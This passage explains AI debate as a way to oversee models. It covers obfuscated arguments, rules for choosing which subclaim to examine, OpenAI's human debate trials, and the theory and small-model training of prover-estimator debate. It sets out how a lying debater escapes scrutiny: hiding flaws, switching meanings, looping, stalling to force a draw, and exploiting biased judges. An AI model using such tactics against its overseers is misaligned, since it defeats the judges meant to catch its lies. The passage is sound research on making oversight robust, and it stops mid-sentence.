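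Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a researcher who asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to collect studies, leave out any with clear flaws, and analyse the rest. The claimant leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. The challenger stops the debate there. Human raters examine the study, and the claimant wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

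The proof guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this figure. A version of the theorem has also been checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

The constants in the proof are large. K limits how much small changes in the judgments can affect the final answer. Even if K is only 1, "close enough" means within about 0.17 percentage points, so the claimant in the caffeine example would need the raters' share to fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. For a procedure of a million steps, each honest debater would make about 80 million predictions per step.

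A more basic drawback, as with the pull request, is that the claimant has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, so the debaters no longer save work by following a single path. They also have to predict human judgments accurately throughout the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this much work could rule out the method for the hardest questions. A model may learn shortcuts from its training data that answer a question in a few steps, while a version that people can judge takes vastly more. If the model's own argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. The claimant would write only 2,000 steps if it wrote the short version, let the challenger choose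 one step, and expanded only that step.

But the challenger may not know which of the 1,000 short steps is wrong. If the model's shortcuts give no answer to some of the questions involved, the liar can make up answers to them. The challenger then has to expand every step to find the false one, which removes the saving and brings back the obfuscated argument problem.

The same post discusses whether the challenger could expose a liar with a planted question. In the factoring example, the challenger multiplies two primes it chose and asks a new copy of the claimant about the result. If the copy says there are no factors, the challenger can prove it wrong. This works only if the planted question looks the same as the questions in the debate. Otherwise, the copy could admit ignorance on the planted question and keep lying on the others. The challenger also can't always plant a question, because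 for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, making a question with a known answer is as hard as solving one from scratch.

The prover-estimator protocol and Li et al.'s design keep the recursion but no longer rely on the challenger to know which branch is false.

### Signs that a challenger is guessing

A designer who lets the challenger choose needs to know whether the challenger's choices reflect knowledge or guesswork. The challenger may guess because the argument is obfuscated or because the challenger is weaker than the claimant. Chen and colleagues point out that debate assumes two equally able models, which may not be realistic. Using the same model for both sides, as Irving and colleagues suggest, addresses the difference in ability, but the challenger may still have to guess when the argument is obfuscated.

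In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a participant suggested giving the challenger more computing time and seeing whether the result of the debate changes. If it does, the challenger had probably missed something it was able to find. The designer learns less if the result stays the same, because in a case like factoring the challenger might find nothing even with a thousand times more computing time.

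The challenger's stated probabilities are another sign of whether it is guessing. A challenger that is sure the main claim is false but can't rank the subclaims by how doubtful they are is probably guessing. In the ball-on-a-string debate, a reader of Barnes and Christiano's post noticed that the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument about equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same pattern for the simplest obfuscated arguments, where a challenger facing q subclaims can give each a 1/q chance of being the false one.

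The remaining signs are inferences from the examples above, and none of these sources proposes them as tests. The most direct test is to give the challenger arguments with a known flaw and count how often it picks the branch containing the flaw. With four branches, guessing would succeed about 25 times in 100 and would be very unlikely to succeed 40 times or more. The flaws should be the kind a trained claimant produces, because a challenger that finds mistakes planted by researchers may still miss the ones a dishonest claimant hides.

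The designer can also test whether the challenger has located the flaw by running several fresh copies of it on the same argument. If only one branch is false, copies that can locate the flaw should all choose that branch, while two copies choosing at random among four branches would agree a quarter of the time. The designer should change the order of the branches between runs, because copies that always pick the first branch would otherwise agree without locating the flaw.

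Designers can also check whether a challenger is finding the flaw or guessing by varying the depth of the argument on test questions where they know the claimant is lying. If the challenger can find the flaw, adding levels should hardly affect how often it wins. If it is guessing among four branches at each level and only one leaf is false, each added level cuts its success rate by three quarters. Without known answers, a run of lost debates proves little, because a challenger also loses whenever the claimant is telling the truth.

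## Letting the suspected liar choose: trials with human debaters

In 2019, a team at OpenAI let the debater who was lying choose which dispute to examine next. The rule came out of an attempt to fix a different problem. Debates kept failing because liars steered them away from their own weak points, so the team narrowed each round to one dispute, which someone then had to choose.

The trials used people in place of AI systems. One expert debater honestly defended the right answer, another defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew less than either decided between them. Barnes and colleagues took their physics problems from *Thinking Physics*, whose problems require more understanding than calculation. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. They wanted judges to find the correct answer more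 than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide.

The team wanted questions that careful judges often got wrong and that no single insight would settle. A question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. If neither debater has an explanation, they have nothing to divide into subclaims.

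### How liars escaped in free-text debates

The team originally planned to have debaters take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and to have workers on the website Mechanical Turk judge the transcripts. The team would then compare these judges with people who had seen no arguments and people who had read a single explanation, right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

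The honest debater often couldn't keep the discussion on the flaw in the liar's argument. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. To avoid answering, the liar pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Liars also did well when they set the terms of the discussion, because they could divide the problem in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

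Paying closer attention would not have helped the judge choose which subclaim to examine. Beth Barnes told AXRP host Daniel Filan that someone listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know which mistake is real, so she wanted the format to use their knowledge.

### The rules of 2019

Each round starts with a claim that one debater defends and an objection that the other defends. It then runs as follows:

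1. Both debaters support their side at the same time, each with two to four subclaims. The statement at the top and its subclaims can take up 250 characters in all.
2. Both debaters can raise any number of objections, either to particular subclaims or to the way the other side's argument fits together. Each debater has another 250 characters for this.
3. The debater who receives an objection concedes it or challenges it. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument.
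4. If any challenged objections remain, one of them becomes the subject of the next round.
5. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or it reaches a fixed round limit. The judge reads mainly the last round, using earlier ones for context, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it.

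Barnes and colleagues let the malicious debater make the choice in step 4 "in order to be conservative".

A liar could still escape by changing what their words meant once they knew which subclaim was being challenged. In the iceberg problem, one debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when its air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could defend either step by switching meanings.

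To prevent this, the rules allowed cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent wrote the statement, before anyone had chosen a branch. People can't be copied as AI models can, so the team relied on backtracking with human debaters. If an answer was surprising, the debaters returned to the earlier statement, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there. This worked only if both people cooperated, including the one playing the liar.

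### Why the worst choice is a useful test

Barnes and colleagues don't explain "conservative" any further, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct with some invented figures. Suppose two disputes are open and the honest debater is right in both. One is simple, and judges side with the honest debater 95% of the time. The other depends on what "displacement" means, and judges get it right only 70% of the time.

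| Who chooses the dispute | Chance that the honest debater wins |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | 95% |
| Coin toss | 82.5% |
| Liar | 70% |

A liar who controls the choice can copy any other way of choosing, including a coin toss, but will do so only if no other strategy works better for the liar. So if honest debaters win 90% of the time when a skilled liar chooses, they should win at least 90% of the time when anyone else does. A poor result is harder to interpret. In this example, the honest debater misses the 90% target when the liar chooses but would meet it by choosing for itself.

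The argument assumes that the liar knows which dispute the judge will find hardest. A clumsy liar might pick an easier one, and the trial would then make the protocol look safer than it is. The argument also assumes that honest debaters would play at least as well under the other rule.

In the example with 64 leaves, a lying claimant who chose the branch could pick a true one every time and never lose. The OpenAI rules prevent this because the liar can choose only among disputed points. In the debate about primes, the honest debater objects only to the liar's count for the lower half. If the liar concedes, its own argument has four primes in each half, which makes eight. If it challenges the objection, it can choose that dispute but not the true count for the upper half.

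The liar can open other disputes by attacking the honest debater's argument. Suppose the honest debater supports the answer eight by counting six primes up to 15 and two from 16 to 20, and the liar objects that there are seven up to 15. The honest debater challenges this, and the liar can now choose between two disputes, though it is wrong in both.

### The price of an uncertain objection

The honest side is safe only if it is right in every dispute it enters. Suppose an honest debater has three objections, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, and the liar knows which are mistaken. If the debater raises all three, there is about a 73% chance that they are all right. Otherwise, the liar can pick a mistaken one and win. If the debater raises only one, it has a 90% chance of being right, so it does better to leave out the other two.

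But keeping quiet can hurt the honest debater, because Barnes and colleagues told judges they could treat a claim as true if both debaters accepted it. If the honest debater says nothing about a subclaim because it is only 60% sure the subclaim is false, the judge may treat the subclaim as established. So when the liar chooses which subclaim to examine, an honest debater with a vague but correct suspicion has no good way to use it.

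Concessions can mislead the judge too. When a debate ended with every objection conceded, the team told judges to assume they would probably have accepted any of those objections. But if an honest debater has a 95% chance of winning after conceding a false objection and a 90% chance of winning a round about it, it will concede, and the judge will draw the wrong conclusion. A liar with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instruction to judges was wrong, but had not settled on a better one.

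### Suspicion without knowing who is lying

In real use, nobody knows which debater is lying, so a protocol has to assign suspicion by role, for example by always treating the claimant as the suspect. The claimant would then choose which subclaim to examine even when the claimant is honest.

| Rule | If the claimant is lying | If the challenger is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Known liar chooses, as in the trials | Liar chooses | Liar chooses |
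| Claimant always chooses | Liar chooses | Honest side chooses |
| Challenger always chooses | Honest side chooses | Liar chooses |

A rule based on roles is therefore conservative for only one kind of lie. If the claimant always chooses, lying claimants get the advantage, and so do honest claimants, who can steer a debate away from points that are true but hard to explain. The rule used in the trials is stricter than either of the others and can't be used outside a trial. It is useful as a test, because if honest debaters win under it in both roles, a designer can be more confident in giving the choice to either role.

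In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the claimant chooses which subclaim to examine. Guan and Hou describe the claimant as untrusted and its opponent as trusted. Both started as copies of the same small model, so the labels reflect their roles, not evidence about their honesty.

Debaters' roles are even less useful for deciding whom to suspect when both sides defend an answer, as they did in OpenAI's trials. If two copies of one model defend different answers, a designer has no reason to suspect one more than the other.

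### Who counts as the weaker party

Letting the weaker party choose is an ambiguous rule, even if it seems fair, because "weaker" could mean under suspicion, less skilled, or losing on the evidence so far. These descriptions may not fit the same debater, since a liar may be the most skilled debater and well ahead.

Letting the suspect choose the subclaim makes for a demanding test. If the suspect loses on a subclaim it chose, it can't complain that someone else steered the debate. If the suspicion is mistaken, the choice goes to an honest debater, which does no harm as long as that debater has a true case to show.

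Giving the choice to the less skilled party could compensate for its disadvantage. In the free-text debates, liars won by controlling the discussion, and an honest debater who is slow or inarticulate could use the choice to direct the debate to the flaw in the liar's argument. This helps only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. If the less skilled party is the liar, the choice would let it avoid scrutiny that it could not otherwise escape. A designer should measure skill in advance, on questions with known answers, because a party could pretend to struggle in order to get the choice. Two copies of the same model should differ little in skill.

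The party that is **losing on the evidence** is the one the judge currently believes less. If the judge leans the wrong way, the honest side is losing, so it gets the choice and can lead the judge to the liar's mistake. If the judge leans the right way, the liar gets the choice, and the honest side has to win on the subclaim the liar prefers. Both outcomes are useful. But the judge has to give an interim opinion in every round, which takes time, and a liar can exploit the rule by looking weak early. This wouldn't hurt the liar's chances under the OpenAI rules, because only the last round decides the debate.

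Barnes and colleagues tried only a version of the first arrangement, with a debater they knew to be lying. The arguments for the other two are untested.

### Both sides nominate and a draw decides

By December 2020, the team had a way to choose the next subclaim without knowing who was lying. Barnes and Christiano describe a version in which both debaters propose where the debate should go next and a random draw picks one of the proposals, so each side controls about half the rounds.

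A liar could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, which left the honest debater with no false claim to pick. So the team also added a branch to every argument, the question of which answer the round's claims supported better. An honest debater could pick that question and explain why the claims were misleading.

Debaters also compared answers to questions instead of calling claims true or false, and they could give probabilities. An honest debater who was unsure about a subclaim could say so instead of having to object or stay silent, as the 2019 rules required.

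A draw is risky if the liar can nominate any branch. In the 64-leaf tree, an honest challenger who knows where the flaw is would nominate the false branch at each level, and the liar would nominate a true one. The challenger has to win all three draws to reach the flaw, which happens one time in eight. Limiting nominations to disputed points solves this, provided the honest side disputes only false subclaims.

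But whenever the liar won the draw, it could also ask the same question again and make that the subject of the next round. Barnes and Christiano call this looping, and point out that such a debate might never reach a claim the judge can understand.

Looping could waste a lot of time. In a simple model, the honest debater needs several choices in a row to reach the flaw, a fair coin decides who chooses in each round, and each repeated question takes the debate back to the start. Getting three choices in a row then takes 14 rounds on average, and getting ten takes 2,046. A limit on the number of rounds would end the debate sooner, but probably before it reached a claim the judge could decide.

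Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about liars forcing a draw as about liars winning, since a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

### Making the chooser pay

To address looping, the team had both debaters say at the end of each round whether they were willing to give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If only one was willing, that debater chose. If both were, a random draw picked one of them. If neither was, the debate ended. Courts use fees and sanctions on appeals for a similar purpose.

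An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can afford to pay several times because it will win the money back when the debate reaches the flaw, but however often a liar pays when facing an honest argument, it won't find a flaw that repays the cost.

In an example with invented numbers, the winner of the debate gets 10 points, the loser gets none, and each side gets 5 if the judge can't decide. Every choice carries a 1-point penalty. A lying claimant's argument has a flaw three levels down.

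| What happens | Honest side's score | Liar's score |
|---|---|---|
| The honest challenger pays three times and reaches the flaw | 7 | 0 |
| The liar first pays for two repeated questions, then gives up | 7 | −2 |
| Nobody pays and the judge can't decide | 5 | 5 |

The honest challenger does better by spending points than by accepting a draw, and a liar who stalls only loses points. If the claimant is honest and the challenger is lying, the challenger might spend points three times and arrive at a true leaf. The claimant then scores 10 and the challenger scores −3.

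It is hard to decide how many points to deduct for each choice. If the deduction were one point and the flaw were six levels down, the honest challenger would lose 6 points by pursuing it. A win is worth only 5 points more than a draw, so the challenger would accept the draw. Deducting half a point solves that problem, since six choices would then use only 3 points. But it would also make stalling more worthwhile for a liar who expects to lose. The liar could ask nine repeated questions, lose 4.5 points, and still come out ahead if they led to a draw, which is worth 5.

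This matters most when the debate limits the number of rounds, because the liar can try to use them all up. Without a limit, it would have to keep stalling forever to avoid losing.

The penalty for choosing a branch also has to suit the way the judge scores the debate. Barnes and Christiano wanted debaters to maximise their expected score rather than how often they won. Suppose the honest debater gives an event a 98% chance, which is correct, and the liar says 99.99%. Under a suitable scoring rule, the liar gains slightly when the event happens but loses heavily when it doesn't. With a standard rule based on natural logarithms, it gains about 0.02 points or loses about 5.3 relative to the honest debater, which leaves it 0.086 points behind on average. If choosing a branch took 0.1 points off a debater's score, the honest debater would lose more by choosing than it could expect to gain from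 exposing this lie.

When neither debater pays, the judge must choose between two answers that nobody has pursued further. Payments deter a liar with a circular argument only if the judge treats a disputed claim as unproven by default. The honest debater can then give a different answer and leave the liar to pay for a defence that never reaches a leaf. If the judge instead tended to believe any claim that nobody had paid to contest, the liar could make circular claims without paying.

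Payments don't help against obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater doesn't know which branch contains the flaw. Guessing in the 64-leaf tree would cost 3 points for a 1 in 64 chance of reaching it.

### What the trials measured

In its trials, the OpenAI team ran debates, mostly among its own members and contractors, to find ways the rules could fail. When it found a failure, it changed the rules and tried again. It had given up statistical comparisons because it could improve the rules faster by checking whether honesty had an obvious advantage. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work and described it as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models.

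The team planned a more formal test. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom the team offered $30 an hour. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. If the liars didn't win, the team would probably recruit more of them or offer prizes. This is a sensible way to test a worst-case rule, since the result depends on how good the liars are.

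The team screened judges, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful judges who still needed help with the physics, but it also makes the debates weak evidence of how an average person would judge.

Neither of the team's two accounts gives a success rate for any selection rule. The rule also changed along with the scoring, the form of the arguments and the screening of judges, so simply comparing earlier and later debates couldn't isolate its effect. The trials are good evidence that looping and evasion are real strategies, because people came up with them, but they don't show whether letting the suspected liar choose works better or worse than a draw or a payment.

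Later trials with human judges did not test who should choose the subclaim. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge decided when to end the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with advice from a single AI, using 68 people with opposing views on COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* makes a similar comparison with 507 people. Debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and nobody chose which subclaim to examine.

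The research organisation Ought (2020) came closer to recursive debate. It divided arguments about film reviews into steps and showed each participant only one step. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, while evaluations that went one or two levels down did better. But nobody had to choose which step to examine, because different people checked different steps.

Guan and Hou compare their main protocol with a version in which a challenger chooses the subclaim, under the same limits on depth and branching. Their debaters are language models. The main protocol also adds stated probabilities, so the two versions differ in more than who chooses.

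A controlled trial would assign the selection rule at random and keep the questions, judges and other rules the same. It would need about 200 debates under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. The trial should include both lying claimants and lying challengers, since a rule can work well against one and poorly against the other. Debaters would also need practice under their assigned rule. Replaying the same objections with a different chooser would not show which objections honest debaters hold back when they know the liar will choose.

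## Letting the claimant choose against stated probabilities

A lying claimant who chose the branches in the 64-leaf tree would never lose. Prover-estimator debate still lets the claimant choose, but the opponent first states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the claimant earns points only where one of those probabilities is wrong. The claimant therefore gains very little by leading the debate to a true leaf that the opponent already thought was probably true.

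Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and released a revision in July 2026 that corrects an error in the main theorem. They call the claimant the prover and its opponent the estimator. The estimator only gives probabilities and doesn't pick a branch or attack any subclaim.

### One round of the protocol

Before the first round, the claimant answers the question and the estimator gives the probability that the main claim is true. In the revised version, each round then has five steps:

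1. The claimant says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The claimant divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using those probabilities, and applies the aggregation rule to it. The claimant gains or loses points according to how the result compares with the estimator's earlier probability for the claim.
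5. The claimant picks a subclaim, and the estimator's probability for it is the one in dispute in the next round.

At the end, the judge decides the leaf, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose the estimator gave the leaf a 70% chance of being true and the claimant says this is too low. If the judge finds the leaf true, the claimant gains 0.3 points. If the judge finds it false, the claimant loses 0.7. The estimator's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If such leaves are true 70% of the time, the claimant's gains and losses cancel out. If they are true 90% of the time, the claimant gains 0.2 on average, which is the size of the estimator's error. In that case, a claimant that named the wrong direction would lose 0.2 on average, and one that said "about right" would neither gain nor lose points.

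The earlier rounds check whether the estimator is consistent. If it gives the current claim a 30% chance but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%, a claimant that called the 30% too low gains from the difference. So the estimator can't give a conclusion a low probability while giving high probabilities to everything that supports it.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round. The claimant can also earn a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw made with the estimator's probability for the main claim.

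### Why hiding a flaw stops paying

When the challenger chooses which subclaim to examine, a dishonest claimant gains by putting the flaw where neither side can find it. Prover-estimator debate puts the burden on the claimant, who must find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities. If neither side knows where the flaw is, the estimator can give probabilities that accurately reflect that uncertainty.

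Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side has any idea which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The claimant will probably pick a true one, for which the correct figure was 0%, so the estimator is off by 0.1 and the claimant gains about 0.1.

The claimant can hide the flaw again by dividing the chosen subclaim into ten more, one of which is false if the subclaim itself is false. The estimator now gives each a 1% chance of being false, so the claimant's gain drops to about 0.01. A third division would bring it down to 0.001.

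A claimant that always says the estimator is too pessimistic averages zero, because it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Higher stakes multiply the gains and the loss equally, so the average stays at zero.

The example also shows why the estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims. Ten independent 90% chances would make the main claim about 35% likely to be true, but the estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero. It avoids this inconsistency by stating that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false.

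This method fails if the claimant knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. The claimant could then pick the false subclaim, say that a 10% chance of falsehood is far too low, and gain 0.9. A reader raised this case in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for non-specialists. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator could also see the claimant's thoughts or context. He expects the protocol to fail if the claimant is much stronger than the estimator.

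### The error in the first version

The changes in the revision suggest that the problem came from estimates that depend on one another. In the 2025 version, the estimator went through the subclaims in order, and each probability depended on the random draws for the earlier ones. The claimant picked a subclaim after seeing the draws. The next round then used the probability the estimator had given for that subclaim at that point in the sequence.

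With the ten subclaims above, a lying claimant could exploit this without knowing anything about the flaw. One time in ten, the first nine draws are all "true". The estimator knows that one subclaim is false, so it must give the tenth no chance of being true. But the draws are only random numbers, so the tenth subclaim is still true nine times in ten. The claimant can pick it, call the estimate too low and gain 0.9 points on average. If it picked the most profitable subclaim after every set of draws, it would average about 0.23 points before any weighting for stakes, when it should average zero.

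In the revised proof, the disputed figure is the subclaim's overall probability, which stays at 90% whatever the draws are.

The first version also assumed that errors shrink on the way up the tree. If every subclaim's estimate was off by less than a certain small amount, the estimate for the claim above had to be off by less than half that amount. This can't hold for overall probabilities, because an estimator can make its errors occur together. For example, it could give a 10% chance that a set of true subclaims are all false together. Each subclaim's estimate is then off by ten percentage points, and so is the estimate for the claim above, however many subclaims support it. The revision lets errors grow on the way up but limits how fast.

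### What an honest claimant earns

The limit is ρ, which measures sensitivity. If each subclaim's estimate is off by at most some amount, the estimate for the claim above is off by at most ρ times that amount. An argument with a small ρ is stable because no small set of mistakes can overturn it.

| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| A majority of 9 must be true, and all 9 are | 1.8 |
| All 4 must be true, and they are | 4 |
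| A majority of 99 must be true, and 66 are | About 4 |
| A majority of 99 must be true, and 50 are | 50 |

Under the completeness theorem, an honest claimant earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of levels, if it can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly and the argument is stable at every level. This holds whatever the estimator does and however much computing power the estimator has. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this lower bound is 1/256 of a point.

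The rising stakes make this possible. Suppose the main claim is true but the estimator gives it probability zero, which denies the claimant the payment of 1/256 at the start. To stay consistent in the first round, the estimator has to give the subclaims probabilities that make the main claim false, so with ρ = 4 at least one of those estimates is off by a quarter or more. The claimant picks the subclaim with the largest error. The estimator can shrink its error again in each round, but the stakes grow just as fast.

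| When the estimator goes back to the truth | Smallest error exposed | Stake | Claimant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Second round | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Third round | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Never, so the judge's verdict exposes it | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

The lie saves the estimator 1/256 but later loses it at least 1/64, four times as much. So its best reply to an honest claimant is to be honest too, and the claimant then gets exactly 1/256.

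If the argument were less stable than the stakes allow for, the estimator could get away with the lie. With ρ = 50, the estimator could turn a complete lie about the main claim into an error of 1/50 after one round, 1/2,500 after two and 1/125,000 at the leaf. With stakes that only quadruple, exposing the last error would gain the claimant far less than the 1/256 it lost at the start. An honest claimant with an unstable argument can therefore receive almost nothing for a correct answer.

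Even when the conditions hold, a margin of 1/256 is small in a game where the last round alone can change a score by a whole point. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, distinguishing an average of 1/256 from zero with reasonable confidence would take about 2,600 debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. In the 64-leaf tree, where a claim is true only if all four of its subclaims are, this is 64, no better than picking leaves at random. The advantage over random picking appears when a claim can be true even if some of its subclaims are false. If each claim needs only two-thirds of its 99 subclaims to be true, three levels contain 970,299 leaves, but ρ^d is still about 64.

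### What a lying claimant earns

The soundness theorem requires neither condition. For any fixed claimant, some estimator limits the claimant's average payoff to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small amount η. The estimator can make η smaller by doing more work.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a claimant that always lies earns at most η, and one that lies on half the questions earns at most 1/512 + η. As long as η is much smaller than 1/256, a claimant that can make stable arguments does best by answering correctly every time.

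In a related result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that training brings both debaters close to the Stackelberg equilibrium. If stability and the claimant's knowledge each fail on no more than 1% of questions, the trained claimant answers fewer than 5% of questions wrong. In the example, this bound requires η to be about 1/25,600.

This is why they describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety. An unstable argument can deprive an honest claimant of its reward, and the system may then fail to learn the right answer. But a liar gains nothing by making its argument unstable. If the claimant's average payoff falls below the known threshold, the developer can tell that training hasn't produced the intended result. However, the payoff means little if the estimator is too weak to reply well.

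The one exception is a mistake about whether pieces of evidence are independent, which does affect safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by supporting each claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a vote, which requires the pieces to be independent. If nine newspaper reports all repeat one false press release, they are all wrong, even though they look like strong support for a claim. The protocol can't detect this, so someone has to check independence by other means. In their summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could do so reliably even with three pieces of evidence.

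### How much work the estimator has to do

In the proof, the estimator needs probabilities that the claimant can't distinguish from the truth, but it doesn't need to know which subclaims are true. Suppose the claimant sees sets of answers, some correct and others drawn from the estimator's probabilities. If the claimant can't tell the two kinds apart on average, it can't reliably say which estimates are wrong or in which direction.

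Brown-Cohen and colleagues build such an estimator by starting with one that treats every combination of answers as equally likely, then correcting it repeatedly. Whenever a test based on the claimant's own abilities can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to make that test less effective. They prove that no such test remains after a limited number of corrections.

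The revised bound on the estimator's size is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η², where q is the number of subclaims per level and n is the length of the question in bits. The factor 2^(3q) arises because every combination of answers needs a probability. With ten subclaims, there are 1,024 combinations and 2^(3q) is about a billion. Each further subclaim multiplies that factor by eight.

This conflicts with the advice to use many pieces of evidence. An argument from 99 papers can have a ρ of only 4, but the factor 2^(3q) would be about 10^89. The proof therefore helps only when the number of subclaims is small and fixed. Nine subclaims that all support a claim are already more stable than four that must all be true, and the factor for nine is about 134 million.

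Depth also adds to the work, because η must stay below a payoff that shrinks with every level. With ρ = 4, each extra level multiplies the bound by at least 16. A tree with ten branches at each node grows only tenfold per level, so the proof guarantees no saving over reading all of it. In practice, an estimator may need much less than the bound, since the proof shows only how much is enough.

The proof also relies on a procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues say plainly nobody can run. Each correction compares the estimator with the true answers, which nobody has. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training a real system would have to find one in some other way.

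### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

Barnes did not think that the new protocol solved the examples in her original post. She reasoned that a judge can already reject obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but honest ones, such as the long physics arguments in her own trials, would then lose too. The hard part is therefore completeness, which means that honest arguments can win, and the new protocol gets completeness by assuming stability.

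She saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought her human debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. It could accept long, delicate arguments, such as mathematical proofs, when the debaters understand them well enough to spot a bad step.

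Irving, a co-author, agreed with her. He said the team hoped to run more trials with people and to build sets of questions that would bring out obfuscated arguments, because later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted such trials to use well-trained judges and to aim for very high reliability, rather than a statistically significant improvement over some baseline.

The objection came from Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the 2025 safety case sketch but not this paper. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their minds substantially, unless they had already seen the problem as one of completeness. He also asked whether Barnes considered the soundness result too weak to matter in practice, given that it shows only that a small enough estimator exists. She answered that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness.

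Barnes objected that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Her objection still applies to the revised definition, which allows such arguments but guarantees little reward for them. If a claim rests directly on 30 steps that must all be true, ρ is 30, and the guaranteed payoff is 1/900 with one level and 1/27,000 with two.

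So the theorem answers half of the old question. It shows how to stop a liar from profiting from a flaw that nobody can find, but not how to reward an honest debater whose only good argument is long and fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to separate mathematical claims from those that rest on noisy evidence. Debaters could then prove the mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

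Another commenter asked what would happen if human judges had a consistent bias, such as rating every gloomy claim as unlikely. Because the claimant both writes the subclaims and picks one, it could look for wordings on which the judges contradict themselves. The estimator would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judges or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this is a serious issue. Biased judges might reach the wrong conclusion even after examining every branch. No selection rule alone can correct that, though Irving thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias.

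### Training small models on the protocol

Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct.

Guan and Hou trained the two debaters separately, starting each from a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Two much stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked each leaf several times, and the majority verdict counted.

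Training ran for up to 100 rounds of updates, with three complete debates on each question in a batch. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch, training it to lower its Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, counted as 0 or 1. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

The claimant received rewards for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for arguments that led to correct answers, and a penalty kept it from moving too far from the original model. It was updated only after every fifth batch, at most 20 times in total. This schedule follows the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to update the estimator several times for each update to the claimant. But the estimator was trained to be accurate on labelled subclaims rather than to win points in the game that the theorem describes.

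Neither model learned much:

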